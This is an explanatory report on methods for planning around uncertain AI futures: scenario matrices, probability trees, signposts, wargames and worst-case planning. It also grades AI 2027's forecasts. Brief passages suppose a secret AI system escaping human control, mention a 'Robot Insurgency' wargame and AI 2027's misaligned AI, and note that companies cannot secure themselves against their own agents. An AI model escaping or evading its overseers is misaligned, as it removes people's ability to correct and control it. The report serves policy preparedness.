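- In Take-Off, the most dangerous system belongs to the American partnership, and British law gives the inspectors no way in.

The right of entry looked like a robust choice in the ministry's own matrix. It remains harmless here, but it achieves the least in the highest-stakes scenario. An agreement with the American government on access for inspectors could achieve more.

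### What the axes hide

The ministry missed this problem because neither of its axes covered where the leading companies would be. People who build a matrix choose the axes early, and everything they write later has to fit them. A factor that isn't an axis can easily be the same in every story.

Both of the larger sets have gaps of this kind. In the Government Office for Science's 2023 set, no scenario scores above 3 for international cooperation, so departments had no highly cooperative world to test policies against. This was partly deliberate, as the team assumed no new action by the British government and left out mostly favourable futures because most of the experts it consulted thought good outcomes would require such action. Augmented Growth, which scores 5 for cooperation, filled the gap in 2026.

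The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) considered a takeoff in which AI goes from doing half of AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It left this out of its nine questions because it thought such a jump would mostly make misalignment more likely. But the jump also matters for preparedness, because it would leave governments no time to respond. CFG also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, which removed 128 of the 512 possible futures. It reasoned that governments would not treat AI as urgent enough without automated research, but they could start racing because they expected it to arrive.

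Every method leaves things out, and a single storyline leaves out more. Using more uncertainties helps, but scenario writers still have to judge which combinations are plausible. The best answer to the criticism is to publish those judgements, as CFG did, so that readers can dispute them. The 2023 British report also offered "wildcards", extreme outcomes that officials could use as shocks in any scenario. In one wildcard, countries depend so heavily on AI that technology companies can influence world events as much as states do.

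### Should each future have a probability?

Neither organisation says how likely its scenarios are. The Government Office for Science argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. It also expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or to move from one to another. This expectation is a sound technical reason to leave out probabilities, which can add up to 100 percent only if exactly one of the listed futures will happen.

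The Government Office for Science had already warned in *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) that numerical forecasts often overestimate or underestimate technological progress, rely on too narrow a range of experts, and may leave out regulation, public acceptance and the effects of combining AI systems. CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about every future and the decisions leading to it.

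The objection is that users cannot weigh one future against another without probabilities. Suppose an emergency team would cost the ministry £20 million and save £1 billion in Take-Off, but nothing in the other scenarios. The team is worth paying for if Take-Off has more than a 2 percent chance. Officials who aren't given a probability may treat the five British scenarios as equally likely. That would give takeoff a 20 percent chance and a slowdown 40 percent, but only because one scenario describes takeoff and two describe a slowdown.

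Making a scenario matrix still involves some judgements of likelihood. Its makers discard combinations they find implausible, and the 2023 report describes its wildcards as possible but not likely by 2030. Users see the results of these judgements but are given no probabilities they could question.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A long, detailed story has a tiny chance of coming true in full, so a probability for it would mean little. The three capability trajectories are much simpler. If the boundaries between them were sharper, exactly one would describe AI in 2030, and forecasters could give each a probability. A ministry could then use the stories to think through the consequences, and the probabilities to decide how much to spend. Often a rough estimate would be enough. To decide on the emergency team, for example, the ministry needs to know only whether the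 chance of takeoff is above or below 2 percent.

### How quickly a set goes out of date

The first British set also shows how slowly official scenarios can appear. The Government Office for Science prepared it in a hurry for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and warned that parts might soon become dated. Short versions of the five scenarios came out in October 2023, with a promise that the full report would follow "shortly". The full report is dated January 2024, but the Office did not publish it until April 2025. Each scenario included turning points for 2025, which was almost a third over by then. The replacement followed in June 2026.

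In November 2026, METR reported that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held and a set of scenarios took two years to get from the workshop to its readers, task length would double about 6.7 times (24 ÷ 3.6), so AI could complete tasks about 100 times as long as when the experts met. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the tasks would be about 11 times as long.

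The Government Office for Science's 2026 report includes both growth rates. Its introduction quotes METR's time-horizon estimates of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. Its evidence annex still gives a doubling time of about seven months, which would have produced only a tenfold increase over the same period.

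These measurements come mostly from software tasks, and a hundredfold increase in task length does not mean a hundredfold effect on the economy. The Office can also reasonably reply that its scenarios describe what AI can do and how it affects people in 2030, without trying to follow each new model, so a surprise in 2026 needn't invalidate the whole set. But what a score means can still shift. The Office gave "AI Wild West", the forerunner of Open Frontier, a 3 for capability in 2023, then lowered it to 1 in 2026 because the scenario now represented a slowdown. A department that kept using the old set could have mistaken that slowdown for average progress.

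CFG concedes that one or two months of AI progress can substantially change the expected path. Frequent revision would help, but it takes time that experts may not have. CFG worked from August 2024 to April 2025 and revised its drafts during that time. For example, it added a more decentralised ending to Take-off after Chinese companies released strong open models. It did not put all of its late changes through another structured expert review.

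### Choosing scenarios by computation

Abdelwahed and colleagues try to address both problems by having a computer generate the set of scenarios. They argue that workshops consider too few factors, favour futures that feel familiar to the experts, and take too much work to repeat whenever conditions change.

Their program, Polyscene, needs a model of the subject, so an analyst first lists the actors, what each wants, and the events that can occur. For each event, the analyst specifies what must be true beforehand and what changes afterward. The analyst also chooses the drivers that distinguish one outcome from another and sets a maximum number of events. Polyscene then finds every outcome it can reach within that limit while meeting the usual standards for scenarios, and returns one chain of events for each. It does not rank outcomes by likelihood, so it treats familiar and strange futures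 equally.

One trial covered relations among six countries as of 1 January 2021, with up to five events. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or at peace, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. The program returned eight scenarios, with wars between five of the pairs, including all three that went to war by January 2026. In a trial on shipping, the program found the Suez Canal blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

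These results are encouraging about coverage, but the researchers built the model after the wars and the shipping crises, so hindsight may have influenced which events they included. The method makes a set of scenarios much easier to update, since an analyst can enter new data and run the program again. It answers the criticism about axes less well, because the program cannot find an outcome that depends on an event missing from the model. Analysts know roughly what leads to wars and blocked canals and what follows, because these have happened many times, but they would have to guess what leads to takeoff and what follows it.

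## How do branching and defence planning methods handle many futures?

A scenario matrix shows which futures could happen, and a probability tree also shows how likely each one is and how one uncertainty affects another.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes eight possible worlds, based on three questions with two answers each. The questions are whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals will find it hard or easy to copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The essay is by Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the American government. The website Kritik Bakış reposted it from the magazine *Foreign Affairs*.

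Sullivan and Feldman give no probabilities, so the ones here are invented. Suppose superintelligence has a 40 percent chance. Catching up has a 50 percent chance of being hard if superintelligence comes and a 30 percent chance if AI plateaus. The chance that China races depends on both outcomes: 80 percent with superintelligence and hard catch-up, 40 percent with a plateau and easy catch-up, and 50 percent in the other two cases.

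| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Probability | Main American task, in Sullivan and Feldman's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Races | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16% | Reach and secure the frontier first |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Doesn't race | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4% | Manage a long lead and earn other countries' trust |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Races | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10% | Strengthen defences against AI that spreads everywhere |
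| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Doesn't race | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10% | Decide how to use a brief lead |
| Five | Plateau | Hard | Races | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9% | Keep up a long innovation race |
| Six | Plateau | Hard | Doesn't race | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9% | Use a comfortable lead to improve safety and share the gains |
| Seven | Plateau | Easy | Races | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 17% | Spread American systems before China spreads its own |
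| Eight | Plateau | Easy | Doesn't race | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 25% | Compete on deployment, as with 5G |

The most likely of the eight worlds, World Eight, has only a 25 percent probability. China doesn't race in that world, but the four worlds in which it races have a combined probability of 52 percent. A planner who prepared only for World Eight would therefore assume that China won't race, even though it is slightly more likely to race than not.

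Sullivan and Feldman recommend choosing the most likely world as a base case, then checking each policy against the most dangerous worlds as well. They also want a plan for each of the eight worlds. Policy can change the probabilities. For example, American export controls could make catching up harder, which could affect whether China decides to race. A planner considering such controls should draw the tree both with and without them.

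Trees quickly become too large to use. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues whose 14 factors could combine in 15,116,544 ways. In another study, Hua and Belfield had 486 combinations and mostly tested European competition law against one factor at a time. This approach saves work but misses how factors interact. For example, people worried about AI might generally prefer human-level AI to arrive later, but prefer it sooner if making it safe turned out to be easy.

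### Short-term questions as signposts

One way to handle many futures is to watch for signposts. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) propose doing this with question clusters, which are varied sets of short-term forecasting questions whose answers would help show which long-term scenario is unfolding. The questions need to be short-term because even the best forecasters do little better than guessing about events three to five years away.

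Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will AI take off?" fails this test. "Will METR report by 31 December 2027 that an AI model can complete month-long software tasks half the time?" comes much closer to passing, though it still needs a definition of a month.

Scoblic and Tetlock's example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, which range from triumph to collapse. Their questions for the triumphant scenario include whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether the Chinese economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023. If forecasters raised the chance of China controlling the island from 10 to 20 percent, the American navy would want to know immediately, but this change alone would reveal little about 2050. If the forecasts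 for all the questions for this scenario moved the same way, the government would have reason to rethink its strategy.

Intelligence agencies already watched for warning signs such as large troop movements. Precise questions make analysts less likely to see what they expect to see, and a varied cluster of questions stops them from relying too much on one sign. Forecasts can also change before the event, which gives more warning.

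Bayes' rule shows how much one answer should matter. Suppose the ministry gives take-off a 20 percent chance, and expects a "yes" to some question in 60 percent of take-off futures but only 20 percent of the others. After a "yes", the chance of take-off becomes:

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43 percent.

If a "yes" were equally likely in both kinds of future, the chance would stay at 20 percent, however dramatic the event. A second question that measures nearly the same thing as the first should also change the estimate very little.

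The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research group, tried a simpler version in *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020). The researchers wrote three scenarios for 2025, based on tensions between the United States and China and the fortunes of the AI industry. They split each scenario into trends that would come before it, chose measurable signs of each trend, and asked volunteers to forecast them. They then compared the forecasts with projections from past data. For trade between the two countries in 2021, the volunteers' forecast was $142 billion below the projection. The researchers divided this gap by the projection's confidence interval of $156 billion to get a "trend departure" of 0.9. They averaged this with figures for visas, public opinion and military flights, and got 0.6 for rising tensions.

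Combining the figures is the hard part. Giving trade more weight and military flights less would raise the 0.6 to 0.8. Page and colleagues did not calculate a total for each scenario, because they thought that would magnify errors. For example, the forecast for remote software jobs departed from its trend by 5.2, far more than any other, and growth in remote work was a sign of the scenario in which tensions fall. Weighting all the trends equally would have put that scenario first because of this one figure, although they judged the other two more likely.

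### Conditional trees for AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied how to find the most useful questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would greatly change that estimate and had at least a 10 percent chance of happening. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

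The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on both how likely an answer is and how much it would change someone's mind. In a simplified example, a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10 percent chance. One possible event has only a 1 percent chance but would raise the estimate to 60 percent. Another has a 40 percent chance but would raise it only to 16 percent. To be consistent, the forecaster must lower the estimate to about 9.5 percent if the first event doesn't happen, and to 6 percent if the second doesn't. The average change is about 1 percentage point for the first event and 4.8 for the second, so the second event is more useful to watch, even though it would raise the estimate by less.

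Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The most informative question of all was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths without an effective response. It scored only about 6 percent of the maximum, so its answer would leave most of the uncertainty about extinction unresolved.

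Another question is about AI systems taking away people's basic freedoms. The answer would be "yes" if, for example, AI systems stopped at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. A reader noticed that the specialists thought extinction more than twice as likely if the answer was "yes", and objected that such a shock might frighten governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six specialists had answered each question. It added that a similar group in a separate study said a series of increasingly deadly AI incidents would make them less worried about extinction, mostly because people would respond. An early disaster can therefore be a good or a bad sign, depending on how people respond.

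The evidence is still limited. The forecasters were predicting how their own views would change, and nobody can check most of those predictions before 2030. Some of the questions won't be answered until 2050 or 2070, far too late to warn of a take-off in the next few years.

### Looking for weaknesses in a plan

Another approach is to start with a plan and ask what could make it fail. RAND researchers developed assumption-based planning for the American army around the end of the Cold War, when the threat that the army had prepared for was disappearing. The ministry could use it to check its inspection plan:

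1. List the assumptions behind the plan, including unspoken ones. The ministry assumes that companies will develop the most dangerous systems in its own country, that it will have a year to train inspectors, and that inspectors can recognise a dangerous system.
2. Find the assumptions that could fail during the life of the plan and would force a major change if they did. The first one fits this description, because a foreign company could easily take the lead.
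3. Choose signposts, such as a foreign system beating every domestic one in the ministry's tests.
4. Take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold or limit the problem early. The ministry could negotiate access to companies abroad.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption to fail. Parliament could let the ministry restrict the use of a foreign system at home.

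This can also make policy arguments clearer. Sullivan and Feldman point out that people who want to concentrate on the most advanced AI assume that breakthroughs are hard to copy, while people who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. The two sides could argue about policy without noticing that they disagree about how hard breakthroughs are to copy. The weakness of assumption-based planning is that people can't list assumptions they don't know they are making, so it helps to bring in outsiders who dislike the plan.

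Robust decision making, which RAND researchers also developed, uses a computer to do this on a larger scale. Analysts define failure, give each uncertain factor a range, and run the plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures. They then look for what the failures have in common, improve the plan, and run it again.

A small version can be done by hand. Suppose the ministry needs 12 months to get an emergency team ready, and will start recruiting once AI can complete tasks of a certain length. It doesn't know how quickly that length will double, or how many doublings will separate this trigger from a dangerous system. The table shows the months of warning in 25 futures.

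| Doublings before danger | 3 months per doubling | 4 months | 5 months | 6 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |

The plan fails in the nine futures with less than 12 months of warning. If danger comes after one doubling, the team is always late. If it comes after two, the team is ready only if each doubling takes at least six months. If it comes after three, the team is late only at the fastest pace.

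If the ministry trained reserves in advance, the team would need only six months, and the plan would fail in three futures. If the plan instead started one doubling earlier, it would fail in four futures, and with both changes it would fail in none.

The plan failed in nine of the 25 futures, but this does not mean it has a 36 percent chance of failing, because the futures may not be equally likely. The ministry now has to judge whether very short warnings are likely enough to justify paying for reserves and responding to more false alarms, and it can do this without an exact forecast of AI progress. But the simulation leaves out the possibility that a company hides its best system, in which case the trigger might never go off.

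### How wargames work

Simulations also tend to leave out confused officials, rivalry and bad communication. Wargames and tabletop exercises put people back into the scenario. A wargame usually has opposing teams whose moves affect one another, while the players in a tabletop exercise may all be on the same side and talk through a prepared crisis.

The organisers first choose what they want to learn, such as who could make a company switch off a dangerous system. They write an opening situation and give people roles as ministers, company executives, foreign governments or the AI. Each team gets its own goals and some private information, then decides what to do over the next week or month of the story. A control team works out the consequences, using fixed rules, dice or its own judgement, and adds new events. The teams respond, and this continues for several rounds. At the end, everyone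 discusses what went wrong and what they would need in a real crisis.

In the ministry's game, the company might refuse to switch off its system without a written order. The technology and interior ministers might each assume that the other can sign one. The players might discover this gap within an hour, though it could go unnoticed in a written plan for years.

Each game follows only one path through a much larger tree of possible events. If three games out of four end in disaster, the chance of disaster isn't necessarily 75 percent, because the same organisers may have written all four and made similar judgements about what happens next. To see how much one factor matters, organisers can change only that factor and play again with several different groups.

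RAND's "day after" exercises put players in the middle of a future crisis, then bring them back to the present to discuss what to do before the crisis. RAND has used the format for advanced AI, for example in the "Robot Insurgency" scenario from *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues.

### Should a planner bet or stay flexible?

Once planners know how each plan would do in different futures, they still have to choose a plan. Suppose the ministry scores three plans from 0 to 10, where 10 is best. These scores are also invented.

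| Plan | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on take-off | 2 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Bet on slow progress | 9 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Flexible plan | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

A planner who assumes that take-off will happen picks the first plan, because 9 is the highest score in that column. One who isn't sure could instead compare each plan's regret, which is the gap between its score and the best score available in the same future. If progress is slow, the first plan scores 2 when the ministry could have had 9, so its regret is 7. The flexible plan's regret is never more than 3, so it has the lowest worst-case regret.

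Regret ignores how likely each future is. Expected value includes this by multiplying each score by the probability of that future and adding up the results. If take-off has a 60 percent chance and the other two futures have 20 percent each:

- Bet on take-off: 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.6
- Bet on slow progress: 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2.8
- Flexible plan: 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.2

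The bet on take-off now has the highest expected value. If the other two futures remain equally likely, that bet is best whenever the chance of take-off is above about 54 percent, the bet on slow progress is best below about 8 percent, and the flexible plan is best in between. Two officials who put the chance of take-off at 10 and 50 percent could therefore agree on the flexible plan without settling their disagreement about AI.

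But in this example, flexibility lowers the score by 2 points if progress is slow and by 3 if there is a take-off. Page and colleagues say that policies that work in every scenario have the same drawback, and argue that planners should hedge less as one scenario becomes more likely than the others.

The flexible plan also depends on the ministry having time to adapt. If take-off happened too fast for that, the plan might score 2 in that future instead of 6. Its largest regret would then be 7, no better than the bet on take-off. The speed of take-off can therefore matter as much as its probability.

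### Planning for the worst case

Some defence specialists want governments to concentrate on the most demanding future, even if it isn't the most likely. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) write that American leaders could see many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest outcomes and had to improvise. Chorev and Predd want American leaders to prepare for an AI crisis this decade, whether or not those leaders expect rapid progress. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from the Canadian think tank CIGI, also urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios.

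Sarma and colleagues also favour preparing for difficult futures. Their 2026 RAND review recommends using AI forecasts to choose scenarios that need a response, just as armed forces plan for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. The review advises against building a strategy around one predicted date and argues that preparations for a hard scenario often help in easier ones.

If that is true of the ministry's plans, the table scores the bet on take-off too low. If the emergency team were useful enough for the bet to score 6 in both milder futures, the bet's largest regret would fall to 3, the same as the flexible plan's. The bet would also have a higher expected value than the flexible plan whenever take-off was more than a third as likely as slow progress. The case for planning for the worst depends largely on how much of the preparation would also be useful in the milder futures.

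Such preparation can also do harm. Sarma and colleagues warn that strict rules introduced too early could favour large companies, block defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost. Almost any amount of spending can also look reasonable when compared with the damage a catastrophe would do.

They recommend matching each policy to the relevant evidence. Governments should base security measures on capabilities AI has already demonstrated, and assume that progress could be fast. They should support research regardless of the forecasts. Governments can help workers in response to actual job losses, but they need to set up the benefits and training programmes years earlier.

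Sarma and colleagues also recommend clear triggers for reconsidering a strategy, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects without human help or automating more than half of AI research. The second trigger would need a much clearer definition to pass the clairvoyance test, and AI companies have most of the relevant data. The RAND review recommends that these companies measure automation in a standard way, but acknowledges that competitors may not want to share the results.

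It also advises against tying these triggers to automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what such events mean, and the right response depends on what else is happening. This advice is sensible for a gradual take-off, but in a fast one, a government could still be discussing the first trigger when the next one occurs. The government could save time by deciding in advance who will meet, how soon, and what they can order without new legislation.

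A more basic objection is that a plan for the worst case may fail in a different kind of crisis. In *The Day After 2* (2026), Lawson recalls a RAND study from 1996 in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. By October 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, and Lawson writes that cyberattacks had been Iran's least effective response. A government that had prepared only for the 1996 scenario would have focused on the wrong threat. The earlier planning may still have helped, since better defences may be one reason the cyberattacks did so little.

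The people who choose the worst case may also benefit from choosing it. Lawson argues that AI companies use their exercises about major cyberattacks both to prepare and to influence Congress. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, Biddle (2026) complains that the technology industry was too busy with imaginary disasters to notice a real crisis between nuclear powers.

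Suppose the ministry prepares for a secret American system escaping human control by giving twelve officials security clearance and setting up a private line to Washington. If criminals instead use a freely downloadable model to attack hundreds of hospitals, the private line is of little use, and twelve officials can't advise every hospital. Trained technical staff and the legal power to act quickly would help in both crises.

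War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* imagines three worlds for the American armed forces. AI transforms warfare in the first, threatens nuclear deterrence as well in the second, and brings only modest advantages in the third. The article recommends measures that would be useful in all three. Before spending its money, the ministry could similarly check whether its take-off plan would help with the hospital attack, by running a tabletop exercise on that attack with only the staff, powers and equipment in the plan.

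## How accurate have the AI scenarios been so far?

Planners can judge how far to trust a dated scenario by checking its predictions for dates that have already passed. The most detailed check of *AI 2027* is *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote the scenario. They concluded that numerical measures of progress were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and judged most of its other claims about 2025 to be on schedule.

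### Turning a story into a score

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the story came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so by this rough count reality moved at a third of the story's pace.

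The graders combined 15 such predictions. When they averaged by category, they got between 58 and 66 percent, depending on the type of average. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84 percent. These figures are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where companies had mostly kept to the story's schedule.

Suppose seven predictions about computing power each score 1, and eight others, two in each of four further categories, each score 0.5. Averaging all 15 predictions gives (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.73. Averaging the same scores within each category first, and then across the five categories, gives (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.6.

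The AI Futures Project prefers to average by category because it is most uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and it can track capability directly. That reason is sensible, but the choice affects the forecast. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of the story's pace, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84 percent, the same arithmetic gives roughly May 2027 to June 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

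### Hits and misses

The authors graded the story again in August 2026, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Two months later, the writer Benjamin Todd compared revenues in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The table lists some of the clearest results.

| Subject | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
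| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Leading company's lead over other companies, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months between the top American companies |
| AI agents that run errands online, mid-2025 | On sale, but not widely used | The same |
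| China's lag behind the best American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |
| Leading company's security, mid-2026 | Can resist criminal hackers and disgruntled staff | Companies can't yet secure themselves against their own AI agents |

Some results depend on which version of the forecast the grader uses. METR measures how long a coding task AI can complete with 80 percent reliability. That length grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, among those that matched the story's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the published graph, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the published line because it was the only one readers had.

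Other predictions were hard to grade or easy to get right. The authors had expected no more incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users provoked them. Then xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", partly at users' prompting and partly unprompted. The story correctly described how companies write rules for their models and train them to follow those rules, but Lifland and Kokotajlo point out that companies were already doing this when the story came out.

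In July 2026, the AI Futures Project added a note that further data put progress at about 75 percent of the predicted pace. Its August update gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. By then it had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the computing figures for late 2025, so part of the apparent speeding-up may come from grading a different set of predictions. Its largest numerical error was about how much the public would worry about AI, although it suspects that it chose a poor survey to measure this.

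These results cover only the part of the story in which the authors mostly extended existing trends. Nobody can yet check the predictions about the takeoff, the misaligned AI or either ending.

### The update of November 2026

The authors' own forecasts changed considerably during this time. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the story had. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reversed part of that change, moving Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster growth in METR's task lengths and the sudden popularity of coding agents. By August the two medians were November 2027 and January 2030, respectively.

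The largest change came after METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the study, examined data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

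Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. (One way to get close to this figure is to take 80 percent of a doubling in multiplicative terms, 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.) This is a larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. The scenario does not reach this speedup until five months later.

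It was also a serious miss for the authors' model. Less than three months earlier, they had published probabilities for how fast AI-driven progress would be. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 percent chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7 times by November 2026. The authors took the miss as a sign that their model was wrong, but could not settle on the reason. One such surprise doesn't prove that a model is bad, since events that good forecasters call 4 percent likely should still happen about once in 25 tries.

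They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo gave this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028.

The reversal shows that a single pace figure is of little use to a planner. In August, AI's contribution to software research was one of the measures on which reality lagged furthest behind the story. In November, a closely related measure, the one that matters most for takeoff, was five months ahead. Much of the change came from better information about one company. A planner who had applied the 75 percent figure to every part of the story would have missed the reversal.

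The new information is uncertain. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. If the true acceleration is near the lower figures, the five-month lead could disappear.

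### Does faster AI research mean superintelligence in 2027?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Karthik Tadepalli also largely accepted METR's findings at first, then changed his mind. His reply, *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), questions both how much AI contributes and what follows from that contribution.

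His main point is that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often accept that AI could automate this research, but they doubt that the resulting systems would quickly master everything else, partly because developers would need data from fields outside AI. METR's report contains no evidence about that step, so it gives these people no reason to change their minds.

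Tadepalli also suggests that faster growth in the computing power used for experiments may have contributed to the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the power used to train models, but not in the power used for experiments. Tadepalli cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If AI were making Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have good reason to buy more computing power for experiments, since each researcher could run more of them.

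Finally, he distrusts employees' reports of their own speed. In informal polls at Anthropic, reported speed-ups reached 12x in October 2026. By Tadepalli's calculation, even a true 7x speed-up would mean that Anthropic should rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was to give up 40 percent of their colleagues, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x. However, the question compared OpenAI's best AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so the answer leaves out any help the older model gave.

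These objections weaken the case for superintelligence in 2027 but don't rule it out. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a middle position. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, warns against treating superintelligence that year as the expected future, and wants plans that would still work if it came later.

### What other graders found

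Forecasters have an interest in how their own forecasts are graded, so outside gradings are valuable, but few are fully independent. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), for example, comes from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original timelines in *AI 2027* and had expected superhuman coders later than the main authors did.

FutureSearch found several close parallels between the story and events up to April 2026. In the story, a model trained to write code and browse the web also becomes a good hacker. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, an ability that Anthropic described as a by-product of better coding and reasoning. The company in the story keeps a dangerous model to itself, and Anthropic restricted Mythos to about 40 organisations. The story's government also sidelines people who sympathise with AI safety. The American defence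 secretary tried to blacklist an entire company, Anthropic, after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, but a judge blocked him. China has a leading role in the story but had done little that was publicly visible.

FutureSearch moved its own forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031 because of these events. It also acknowledged that a story is hard to grade because nobody can measure how many details were right or how close they came. Someone who looks for parallels in a long story will usually find some, so a fairer method is to list the predictions first and then grade them all.

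An independent online tracker grades 53 predictions from the story. By spring 2026, it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 were only starting to show signs, and 9 were not yet testable. The first three groups make up 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51 percent. That share rises to 87 percent if we leave out the 22 predictions without a clear result. The tracker's creator noticed that predictions about security and government were doing better than those about AI's abilities.

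Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) also predicted human-level AI by 2027. Two years later, an outside reviewer assessed eight of its main claims. The three about AI's skill at office work, the growth in effective computing power, and the huge sums companies would spend on AI were on track. Two others remained open, and two were too early to grade. The reviewer marked the remaining claim, that freely downloadable models would fade, as wrong because Chinese models of this kind were only months behind the best. Readers objected that companies with closed models were still ahead, which may be all that Aschenbrenner meant.

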